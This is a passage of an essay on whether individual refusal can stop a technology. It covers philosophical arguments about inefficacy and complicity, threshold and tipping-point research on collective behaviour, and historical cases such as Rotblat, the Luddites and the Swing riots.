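Philosophers call this the inefficacy argument, and Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, gives a compact version of it. Applied to refusal, it goes like this:

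1. If enough people refuse, there will be less harm.
2. But there will be just as much harm whether or not I refuse.
3. If my act makes no difference to an outcome, that outcome gives me no reason to do it.
4. So the harm gives me no reason to refuse.

Everyone can reason this way, and if they all do, they will together cause a harm none of them wants. The argument is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. As Kagan (2011) puts it in *Do I Make a Difference?*, their theory seems to fail here even by its own standards.

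Derek Parfit illustrated the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an example that Nefsky (2023) also uses in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand other people each have a pint of water that they could pour into a cart. The driver will share the water equally among the men, so each pint gives each man one extra drop, which seems too little for him to feel.

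Parfit replied that an effect can matter morally even if nobody can perceive it. A ten-thousandth of a pint does very little for one man, but the donor gives it to ten thousand men. He also held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

Kagan accepts that some harms may be imperceptible but doubts that pain can be, since pain is bad because of how it feels. He also finds it unclear how a group's duty becomes a duty for one member. Giving each person an equal share of the credit doesn't solve this. If five people save 25 lives and four could have done it, an equal share would credit the fifth with five lives. She might then stay with the group, where she adds nothing, instead of saving someone else.

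Kagan argues that cases like the desert can't exist. He imagines a machine with a thousand switches, each of which increases a victim's electric shock by an amount too small to notice. With no switches on, the victim says he is in no pain, and with all of them on he says he is in agony. If he is asked after each switch is turned on, his answer must change at some point, so at least one switch makes a difference he can report. Nefsky (2016) still maintains in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference.

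### A small chance of a large effect

If some acts do trigger a change, a refuser can estimate the average effect of her own. Kagan's example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens. On average, then, buying one chicken causes the butcher to order one more.

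The chance that one purchase changes the butcher's order depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, he orders two crates, as he would for 66, so no single purchase makes a difference. If exactly 50 people buy chickens, any one of them could have prevented the second crate by not buying.

The same reasoning works for any crate size, and for refusals as well as purchases. If every *T*-th refusal leads a producer to make *T* fewer units, each refuser has a 1/*T* chance of being pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have been different without her refusal. Her expected effect is 1/*T* × *T* = 1 unit, so she doesn't need to know *T* to work it out.

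Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often know enough to see that their chance is far below 1/*T*. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. Kagan's reasoning would give a buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts. But sales have never come near 18,000, so the chance and the expected effect are both almost zero.

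Real supply chains have similar buffers. Shops sell leftover meat to dog-food plants, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford, whatever the price of beef. Someone who turns off the lights at home lowers the load on the grid by less than the power company can measure.

This invented example shows how much depends on the buffer. Suppose 1,000 engineers could work on a project that will collapse if at least 400 of them refuse. One engineer's refusal is pivotal only if exactly 399 of the other 999 refuse.

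| What she knows about the others | Her chance of being pivotal |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so any number of refusers is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each has a 40% chance of refusing | about 1 in 39 |
| Each has a 35% chance of refusing | about 1 in 7,400 |
| Each has a 30% chance of refusing | about 1 in 190 billion |

Budolfson is right that the distance to the tipping point can matter much more than the number of people, so a refuser close to that point has a much better chance of making a difference than Kagan's formula suggests. The last three rows assume that the engineers decide independently and that the refuser knows their exact chance of refusing. If she knows only that it lies between 20% and 50%, her chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 300. Buffers are therefore a stronger objection in an old market with steady sales than for a new technology that few people have had the chance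 to refuse.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) adds that the argument from buffers may apply as much to a group as to one person. If 2,000 extra customers bought Richard's shirts together, he would still print 20,000. A determined minority smaller than the buffer has the same problem as a single refuser. But a butcher whose sales stay low for months will probably order less and keep the same buffer, so a lasting refusal has a better chance of making a difference than a brief one.

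### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky thinks both sides wrongly assume that an act can help to bring about a result only if it might make the difference. Voters in a large election often see their vote as progress towards a win, without imagining that it will decide the result. She thinks they are right, and that an act can help as long as the outcome is still open and depends partly on how many people act the same way.

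This condition rules out useless gestures. In a variation on the desert example, Nefsky supposes that a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart whatever anyone gives. Someone's pint might then be part of the water the men drink, but it would not help them. In another of her examples, two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by puts in five dollars and another puts in ten, which together buy three bars. A third person who adds a quarter has taken part, but the hikers get no more food.

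Nefsky concludes that people do have an obligation in such cases, but can meet it over time. Someone worried about the climate should refrain from driving and flying often enough, but need not do so on every occasion. This standard is sensible for small, repeated choices. It is less useful to an engineer who has one career to give up, because she needs to know how much her refusal would help, and it may help very little if the outcome is nearly settled.

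### George and the keener chemist

Sometimes a person who refuses knows who would replace them. The best-known example is in the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him work at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that if he turns the job down, it will go to a man with no such scruples who will push the research ahead faster.

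If only results count, George should take the job, since his family will gain and the weapons will arrive later. Williams thought this was probably the wrong answer, and he objected even more to the reasoning behind it. That reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as one more preference to weigh against everyone else's, when they are what makes his actions his own. Williams said that George would lose his integrity by taking the job.

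Nefsky points out that George's problem differs from that of the people with the water. Their outcome is open, while Williams stipulates that the harm will happen whatever George does. Without that stipulation, it wouldn't be puzzling why George has a reason to refuse.

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the work that a refuser declines, and in real jobs it is usually partial. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay attracts 2% more chemists to weapons work but leads the laboratories to hire 1% fewer. If one chemist withdraws permanently, pay rises slightly and the laboratories employ, on average, a third of a chemist fewer. If they must fill a fixed number of posts, they employ as many chemists as before but pay each of them a little more.

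A refusal can also delay the work while the employer looks for someone else, and the replacement will often be less able, since he wasn't the employer's first choice. Colleagues may reconsider their own jobs. All these effects are larger when the skill is scarce. But refusals can also do harm. If every chemist with scruples leaves, nobody still in the laboratory may be willing to report a leak or argue against a dangerous test. Inga Thorsson helped stop Sweden from building a nuclear bomb by working inside the governing party, where a newcomer would have had less influence.

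Even when refusing changes none of this, George may have reason to avoid complicity, which means taking part in a wrong that others are committing. Nefsky describes someone about to shoot a victim, who will certainly die. A second person who fires at the same moment makes the victim no worse off, yet most people would say she had a reason not to shoot. Budolfson doubts that complicity explains much about shopping, because a purchase that makes no difference to a firm's revenue doesn't support the firm. His doubt applies less to George, who would be doing the work himself.

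A common objection is that George would be protecting his own integrity while other people suffer for it. The objection is strong in Williams's case, because the rival would produce the weapons sooner than George would. It is much weaker when refusing doesn't change the outcome, since only the refuser and his family then suffer for his integrity.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat faced something like George's choice. By his own later account, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. He had joined only to deter Hitler, so he asked to leave, and left at the end of December. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds.

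His departure had no visible effect on the bomb. Thousands of people worked at Los Alamos, the main design was well advanced, and the first test took place less than seven months later. His example could not influence colleagues either, because he had agreed to say he was leaving for personal reasons after security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. Leaving in 1944 did end his own part in a weapon he no longer thought justified.

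His later work had more influence. In the 1950s he showed that a new American hydrogen bomb produced far more radioactive fallout than the public had understood. He signed Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and let scientists from both sides of the Cold War discuss arms control in private. Supporters credit Pugwash with helping to make possible the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, though governments had their own reasons to sign it. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

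Not all of this resulted from his refusal. Leaving the project made him a more convincing critic of nuclear weapons, but it was not essential. Victor Weisskopf stayed at Los Alamos until the end of the war and still attended the first Pugwash conference. Rotblat might have done much the same later work if he had stayed too. His departure in 1944 is a good example of a refusal made for a strong reason of conscience that had almost no effect on the outcome.

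### When people who reason alike decide alike

So far, each refuser has treated the others' decisions as fixed. But people with similar training and values often reach the same conclusion for the same reasons. If an engineer decides to refuse after thinking carefully about a project, her decision is some evidence that others like her will refuse too. Philosophers disagree about whether this evidence also gives her a reason to refuse.

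The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows where they disagree. Two rivals, A and B, get 3 points each if both refrain and 2 each if both build. If only one builds, the builder gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will make the same choice as A. If A refrains, it can expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points. If it builds, it can expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 points.

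Evidential decision theorists hold that a person should choose the act with the best result she could expect on learning that she had done it. They would tell A to refrain, as they would whenever the chance of a matching choice is above 75%. Causal decision theorists hold that she should consider only what her act would cause. They would tell A to build, because B decides separately and A gets one more point by building, whatever B does.

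Causal theorists support their view with an imagined case in which a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Quitting would then be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it would not protect her. Evidential theorists can answer that someone who has noticed her craving already has evidence that she carries the gene, and quitting adds none. They add that people who follow their advice tend to do better in games against people like themselves. Causal theorists reply that these players are lucky to have such opponents, and that each would have done even better by building.

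The dispute matters in large groups because weak evidence about many people can add up. Suppose an engineer has seen 40 of 100 colleagues refuse, and she treats her own choice as one more observation. By a standard statistical rule, she should then expect about 40.8% of those yet to decide to refuse if she refuses, and 39.8% if she doesn't. Among 1,000 people, that is a difference of about ten refusals. An evidential theorist can count all ten in favour of refusing, while a causal theorist counts only the engineer's own refusal, because the others will do the same whatever she decides. Even on the evidential view, ten is an overestimate if she has unusual reasons to refuse, such as savings that her colleagues lack.

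### Regan's alternative

The legal philosopher Donald Regan proposed a different approach in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). He showed that a group can get a poor result even when each member does what is best given what the others do. The table below uses the numbers from his main example, but the story is invented. A weapons project needs two chemists. If both refuse, the project ends. If both accept, they can at least make it safer. If only one accepts, he has to work with a careless replacement. Each cell shows how good the result is for the world.

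| | Second chemist refuses | Second chemist accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First chemist refuses | 10 | 0 |
| First chemist accepts | 0 | 6 |

If both accept, a refusal by either one alone would reduce the result from 6 to 0, yet together they have lost 4 points. Kagan's expected-value calculation would not help them, because each is already making the best choice given what he expects of the other.

Regan's rule is that each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best result they can, given how those who aren't cooperating will behave. If both chemists are willing to cooperate, they should both refuse. If the second is determined to take the job, the first should take it too, at least as far as results are concerned. The rule requires no useless sacrifice. It also doesn't depend on treating one's own choice as evidence about strangers, since people who follow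 it find out who is willing and then agree on what to do.

The hardest part of refusing together can be finding out who else would refuse. People who doubt a project may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, and some who promise to refuse may not mean it. Secrecy made this harder still at Los Alamos. Rotblat had agreed to tell a story that hid his doubts, so if other scientists there had been ready to leave with him, they would not have learned that he felt the same way.

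## How a small group moves a large one

Some of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos may have been willing to leave if others had gone first. Many people who would not refuse alone would join ten others who had refused, but those ten may never do so if each is also waiting for someone else.

### Waiting for others to go first

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. In his main example, a riot, joining becomes safer as the crowd grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Refusing to work on a project similarly becomes safer for an engineer as others refuse too, because her employer can replace one refuser more easily than fifty.

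Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in and the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

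The average opinion in a group is therefore a poor guide to what the group will do. Chance can also decide the outcome. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city with the same even spread of thresholds, 37% of them will have nobody willing to start. Another 14% will have one person willing to start but nobody with a threshold of 1 to join in. So in about half of all crowds, at most one person riots.

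Real groups may be less fragile than this. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time, mostly when the number already acting is close to the threshold. They used groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and a spread at which Granovetter had found outcomes especially unstable. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everyone. With occasional departures, practically all of them did within 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was reached and filled the gap. In groups of ten, the outcome remained hard to predict. One missing person may therefore matter a good deal in a small laboratory but much less in a large profession.

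These results come from simulations, and thresholds are hard to measure in real people. Granovetter describes one attempt by David Dozier, who studied when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 villages and used them to predict what happened in the other five. His predictions beat the standard methods only when the women's backgrounds explained more than half of the variation in their thresholds, and some of those background facts were impossible to know in advance.

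### Why the shift comes as a surprise

People who are waiting for others to act often hide what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) calls this preference falsification and uses it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. His chief opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, publicly predicted the monarchy's collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

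In Kuran's model, a person weighs the rewards of supporting each side against the discomfort of pretending. The rewards, such as comradeship and a sense of importance, grow with the number of supporters. Let *x* be her private view, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and let *S* be the share of people she expects to support the opposition publicly. If the rewards and the discomfort matter equally and grow in proportion, she gets (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*) from supporting the government and *S* + *x* from supporting the opposition. She therefore supports the opposition if

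*S* > 1 − *x*

This gives her a threshold like those in Granovetter's model. If her private view is 0.9, she will speak out once she expects more than 10% of people to do so. In a country where everyone's view is 0.9, everyone will publicly support the government as long as they expect less than 10% of people to side with the opposition. If a demonstration raises that expectation to 11%, they will all change sides. Free riding doesn't prevent the revolution in this model, because people choose a side for the personal rewards, not for their tiny effect on who governs.

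Once people speak freely, the old grievances become obvious, and historians can explain why the government was bound to fall. A technology might look inevitable beforehand for a similar reason, if the people who could stop it each think they are alone in wanting to.

But a campaigner can always claim that a silent majority agrees with her. Sunstein (2019) argues in *#MeToo As A Revolutionary Cascade* that when people feel oppressed, their true preferences and thresholds are probably impossible to observe, and nobody could foresee how they will affect one another. A secret ballot or an anonymous survey can help reveal what people think if they trust that it is secret.

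A rush to the winning side also doesn't prove that people agreed with it all along. *Private Truths, Public Lies*, The New Republic's review of Kuran's later book, quotes a Hungarian speaking a year after the fall of communism: "Today, you can't find a Communist anywhere." Some of the people who no longer called themselves Communists had presumably never believed in communism, while others still believed in it but now had reasons to hide it.

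People can also overestimate a movement's chances. In an article summarised by the Independent Institute, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp uses surveys from 1990 to argue that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. The protesters were surveyed after the Berlin Wall had fallen, so they may have remembered more confidence than they had felt. If Opp is right, some people take part because they expect too much, which fits James's view that faith in a result can help bring it about.

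### How a steady minority changes minds

Granovetter and Kuran take people's private views as given. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici asked whether a minority could change them. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority* (1969), he and his colleagues showed 36 blue slides to groups of six and asked each person to name the colour. Two of the six were working for the experimenters. In some groups these two called every slide green, and in others they called 24 green and 12 blue. Control groups had no such members.

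| Condition | Share of the real participants' answers that were "green" |
|---|---|
| Two people always say green | 8.42% |
| Two people say green two-thirds of the time | 1.25% |
| Control | about 0.25% |

In the experiment by Moscovici et al., a consistent minority had nearly seven times the effect of an inconsistent one. But the consistent minority made up a third of the group, and more than nine in ten of the participants' answers were still correct. A colour discrimination test suggested that the consistent minority had changed how participants classified colours as well as what they said aloud.

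Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) later made a stronger claim, reporting that a minority could change even the afterimage people saw when a slide disappeared. Other researchers failed to replicate this. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* found similar shifts whether the odd answer came from a minority or a majority. The results fitted the simpler explanation that people who hear a strange answer look at the colour more closely.

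The basic finding has more support. *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) describes an earlier meta-analysis, led by Wood, of 97 experiments on minority influence. The meta-analysis found that minorities had the most influence on private opinions about related issues, and less on what people said in public about the disputed issue. Refusers may therefore be persuading more people than they can see, but private doubt does not stop a technology until people act on it.

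These experiments usually give the minority no special competence or status. A famous biologist who calls for a halt has both, so the experiments probably understate her influence. *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latane and Wolf, 1981) uses one formula for both kinds of group, in which influence depends on the product of a group's strength, immediacy and number of members. On this theory, a few people can make up for small numbers with high standing or close contact, as Crutzen did when he reopened research on geoengineering.

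Moscovici thought consistency mattered most. According to Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, he also thought a minority should appear confident and unbiased, and resist pressure. People who give up income or a career for their position can show several of these qualities at once. But the colour study is weak evidence that a minority could persuade people to give up something valuable, because nobody in it lost anything by saying "green".

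### The 25% experiment

Critical mass is the number or share of committed people beyond which others follow without further pressure. The best-known experimental estimate comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. Players saw only their partner's answer. Every group soon settled on one name.

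The experimenters then had a committed minority in each group always use the same new name. In the five groups where this minority was under 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the groups where it was 25% to 27%, the name spread to between 72% and 100% of the others, and at 31% it spread to everyone. In one pair of groups, a single extra person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

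A quarter is enough, even though the new name pays better only when more than half of a player's partners use it, because people judge from a few recent encounters. The experimenters modelled players who remember their last 12 encounters and switch if they heard the new name in at least seven of them. If 25% of partners use the new name, a player has about a 1 in 70 chance of having heard it that often. If only 15% use it, the chance is about 1 in 1,500. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so above a certain point, about 24% in the model, switching becomes self-sustaining.

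Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal. In their model, critical mass is a little over 10% if people remember four encounters, but 40% if they remember 100. It is also less than 10% if matching on the new name is worth twice as much as matching on the old one.

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Xie and colleagues started from different assumptions and put critical mass at about 10%. Their simulated people can hold two opinions at once. They pick one at random when they speak, and if the listener already holds it, both keep only that opinion. Real players in the naming game keep using the established name longer, because they lose money whenever they fail to match. The experiment did not support a figure as low as 10%.

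Later experiments also suggest that no single size of minority is always enough to change a group. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler gradually changed what participants preferred while penalising anyone who differed from the rest. A threshold model correctly predicted 96% of the time whether a group would give up a norm that had become harmful. Many groups kept the norm even though most members would have gained by dropping it. In 2025 Baronchelli, who had worked on the original naming experiment, joined Ashery and Aiello to run a similar game with AI language models. The minority needed to overturn a convention was much larger for some models than for others.

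### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners often cite a much smaller number, 3.5%. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied mass movements against governments and found that none had failed when at least that share of the population took part at the movement's peak. In a country of 10 million, that is 350,000 people.

Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, warns against treating the 3.5% figure as a recipe. It describes past movements, and a campaign that reaches it without building wider support may still fail. Bahrain's movement of 2011–2014 failed despite drawing more than 6% of the population at its peak. Organisation, momentum and leadership are probably as important as numbers, and often come before large turnout. The figure isn't a minimum either, since most of the nonviolent mass movements that succeeded never reached it.

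A crowd that large also partly reflects support the movement already has. For every person willing to face the police, several others may sympathise but stay at home. A group supported by only 3.5% of the population would be in a much weaker position than the movements Chenoweth studied.

Governments depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can all stop cooperating. Bahrain's government depended on them less, because troops from Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states came to its aid. Opponents of a technology have a similar problem when its developers live abroad or have customers elsewhere.

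### Why the percentages don't carry over

In the naming game, each player wants to do what the others do, but people who could profit from a technology may want to do the opposite. Suppose 11 firms can make a product, and those that do share a profit of 110 million euros equally. The table compares what a player gains by adopting the new name with what a firm gains by refusing to make the product.

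| Others who have already switched or refused | Player's gain from switching, per round | Firm's gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20 cents | −€10 million |
| Half | 0 | −€18 million |
| 90% | 16 cents | −€55 million |
| All | 20 cents | −€110 million |

Switching becomes more attractive to the remaining players as others switch, whereas each firm that refuses makes refusing more expensive for the rest. The first firm to refuse gives up 10 million euros and the last would give up 110 million, so the firms have no tipping point at 25% or any other share. Granovetter allows for people who will never join a riot, whatever the crowd does. Such people hardly matter in a riot, but a single firm that will never refuse gets the whole market if the others do.

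The refusers could try to make building unprofitable. If ten firms have refused, they would need to cost the last firm more than 110 million euros, or 11 million per refusing firm on average, by turning its customers and staff against it or by getting a government to fine it. A small group would struggle to do this without legal power.

Centola and colleagues also counted a trial as a success if more than half of the other players adopted the new name. That is a reasonable standard for a convention, but not for a technology that one builder can make dangerous for everyone. Even if 72% refused, more than a quarter would still be building. The players met at random, but a laboratory in another country may have no contact with the refusers.

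The figures are more relevant to technologies that are useful only when other people have them. A messaging service is useless without other users, so refusal can spread through a circle of friends much as a new name spread through the groups. Something similar may happen among rivals who all fear a technology and would rather stop if the others do, a situation called an assurance game. It can also happen among employees, who risk less by refusing together. In each case, people find it easier to refuse when others do, but nobody has shown that the critical mass would be 25%.

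### Ways to win without a mass following

A minority may have the power to change what others are allowed or able to do, even if it can't count on them to copy it. Suppose two rival parties hold 48 and 47 seats in a 100-seat parliament. A third party with the remaining five can give either of them a majority, and it may get a ban on a technology in return if it cares about the ban more than anything else on offer.

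A committed bloc can also have a large effect on a popular vote, as the geneticist Lionel Penrose worked out in 1946. If 50 of 1,000 voters always vote against a technology and the other 950 vote by coin toss, the opponents win about 94% of the time. In an electorate of a million, a bloc of 2,000, or 0.2%, would win about 98% of the time, because the random votes cancel out more evenly.

Real voters respond to the same news and campaigns, so their votes aren't like independent coin tosses. If each of the other 950 voters has only a 45% chance of voting against the technology, the bloc's chance of winning falls to about 7%. A small minority therefore has the most influence when everyone else is almost equally divided, as in the Austrian referendum. A law passed by vote also binds the losing side, including the firm that would profit from being the last builder, but only within one country.

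Refusers who control a chokepoint don't need a majority either. The Sámi and environmental groups who opposed Harvard's balloon flight had to persuade only the project's advisers and the company that ran the launch site.

Scarce skills give a minority a weaker version of the same power. Suppose 40 people in the world know how to build something, and each project needs ten of them. If 12 refuse, the remaining 28 can staff only two projects instead of four. To stop the work altogether, 31 would have to refuse, which is a large majority. Employers can also train replacements, though this may take years.

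A small group of buyers can sometimes change a product for everyone. In *Skin in the Game* (2018), the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls this minority rule. People who keep kosher won't drink anything that isn't kosher, but nearly everybody else will drink both kosher and non-kosher drinks. A manufacturer can therefore make all its drinks kosher, which is easier than running two production lines. By Taleb's count, fewer than 0.3% of Americans keep kosher, yet almost all drinks in the country are kosher.

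The minority has more influence if its members are spread out. Suppose 3% of people refuse a food, and anyone who cooks for a group serves only what all the guests will eat. If the refusers are scattered at random, about 11% of groups of four and 46% of groups of 20 will include at least one. If they all live in one neighbourhood and eat together, very few other groups will have to adapt.

Cost matters just as much. Suppose a manufacturer earns 2 euros from each of 1,000 customers, and 30 more people will buy only if it changes the product. The change would bring in another 60 euros, so it is worth making if it adds less than about 6 cents to the cost of each unit. If it adds more, the manufacturer will ignore the 30 or sell them a separate version at a higher price.

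Taleb thought minority rule could also work against genetically modified food, since people who eat it will eat the unmodified kind too. But more than 90% of the maize and soybeans that American farmers plant are genetically modified. Farmers find these crops cheaper or easier to grow, and shops can sell unmodified food separately. Minority rule is therefore most likely to work when refusers object to one ingredient or feature that a supplier can cheaply remove. It gives them little power over a technology whose main benefit is the thing they object to, or over a supplier that doesn't need their business.

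### When the minority wants the technology

The committed players in the naming game were trying to introduce something new, so they resemble a technology's promoters more than its opponents. A few enthusiasts who insist on using one messaging service can bring their friends onto it, because installing another app is easier than changing the enthusiasts' minds.

Preference falsification can also help a technology's promoters. Many scientists who privately wanted to study geoengineering may have been waiting for someone like Crutzen to speak first. Once someone does, a taboo can collapse suddenly, as governments sometimes do.

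Either side can also pretend to be larger than it is. Centola and colleagues give the example of the Chinese government, which has used people to post anonymously online and change the subject from public complaints to national pride. In their experiment, players could not tell who was working for the experimenters. A company could hire people to praise its product, and a government could pay people to attack a rival country's products.

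When one builder is enough, promoters can also ignore everyone they fail to convince, while their opponents cannot.

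## Refusal by workers, voters and consumers

Most people who object to a technology don't help build it, so they can't stop it by refusing to work on it. They can still try to make it too costly to use, vote against it or refuse to buy it. English workers twice tried the first approach by smashing machines, with very different results.

### The Luddites

In March 1811, framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking into workshops and smashing stocking frames. They claimed to follow a leader called Ned Ludd, who probably never existed. The stocking frame was more than 200 years old, and the knitters used it themselves. They were angry at employers who cut wages or used wide frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings, and they wanted to limit how employers used the machine. The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, joined in early in 1812. They wanted to get rid of gig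 mills and shearing frames, which could do the same work with far fewer men. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that had power looms.

The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for crimes that included the murder of a mill owner and an attack on a mill. The last big raid came in 1816, when Luddites wrecked more than 50 machines at John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved to Devon and went on making lace by machine.

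Some Nottinghamshire knitters won higher wages for a time, but the machines spread. Between 1806 and 1817, the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72 and the number of mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462, according to figures the historian E. P. Thompson quotes in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 100,000 twenty years later. At most, the Luddites' attacks may have briefly delayed the spread of machines in some areas.

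### The Swing riots

Farm labourers had more success resisting the threshing machine. In winter, men threshed by hand, using a flail to loosen grain from its husks. According to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), this work supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

In August 1830 labourers in Kent started to destroy threshing machines, and the unrest spread to 45 counties. Threatening letters were signed "Captain Swing", an invented name. By the end of the year, rioters had attacked 514 of the machines. They also burned ricks and barns, and demanded higher wages. The army put the riots down. The courts passed 252 death sentences, but the government carried out only 19. It also transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

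Caprettini and Voth tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no known machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one. Part of this gap is inevitable, because rioters could not attack machines in a parish that had none, but such attacks made up only about one in six incidents.

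Comparing parishes with and without threshing machines could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and, in 1830, fewer riots, although clay had made no clear difference to unrest in earlier decades. Using this method, they estimate that one extra machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3. Newspaper advertisements also missed most machines, covering only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one. The evidence that machines caused riots is much better than the estimate of how many they caused. The link was only a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look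 for other work.

In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on their former scale after the riots, and they judged this the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. Many farmers in southern England still used flails in the 1840s. Machines took over from about mid-century, when contractors began hauling steam-powered ones from farm to farm. This suggests that the riots delayed the machines by perhaps ten to twenty years, though the delay varied by county and the evidence comes mostly from descriptions of local farming rather than counts of machines.

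*Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper that preceded Caprettini and Voth's article, reports in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting both slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. This claim deserves less weight because the published article's abstract omits it. Labour was also cheap and plentiful in the southern counties, which would have slowed the machines' return even if nobody had rioted.

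### Why farmers gave way and mill owners did not

The government punished both movements severely, so repression doesn't explain the difference. Cloth manufacturers had more reason than farmers to keep their machines. A manufacturer who gave up his shearing frames would lose sales to competitors who kept theirs. A farmer who went back to the flail still had the same grain to sell at nearly the same price, though he paid somewhat more in wages.

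A farmer who gave up his threshing machine might even come out ahead if his neighbours did the same, because farmers paid much of the tax that supported the unemployed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a parish has ten farmers and a machine saves each of them £30 a winter. The men each farmer lays off need £35 in poor relief, and the ten farmers split the bill equally. If only one farmer buys a machine, he gains £26.50, because his share of the relief is £3.50. If all ten buy machines, each saves £30 but pays £35, and so loses £5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the rioters helped farmers out of it by making it dangerous to own a machine.

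The machines were also expensive and unreliable. A farmer who had lost one had to weigh the price of another, and the risk that someone would burn his barn, against a fairly small saving. A mill owner had more to protect and could protect it more easily. When more than a hundred Luddites attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds in 1812, he and a few armed men drove them off.

Many farmers sympathised with the labourers, or at least preferred higher wages to higher rents and tithes. Some took their own machines apart before the crowd arrived. Kent magistrates gave the first machine-breakers only a few days in prison. Norfolk magistrates publicly advised farmers to stop using the machines, and the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked them for it. The labourers therefore faced people already half willing to give way, while the Yorkshire croppers faced owners who had staked their businesses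 on the machines.

### The vote on Zwentendorf

Austrians who opposed nuclear power eventually got a legal way to stop a nuclear plant, but it took them most of a decade. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* describes a 1970 protest at the Zwentendorf site that drew about 200 people. In the early 1970s, more than half of local residents supported the plant, and another 30% were indifferent.

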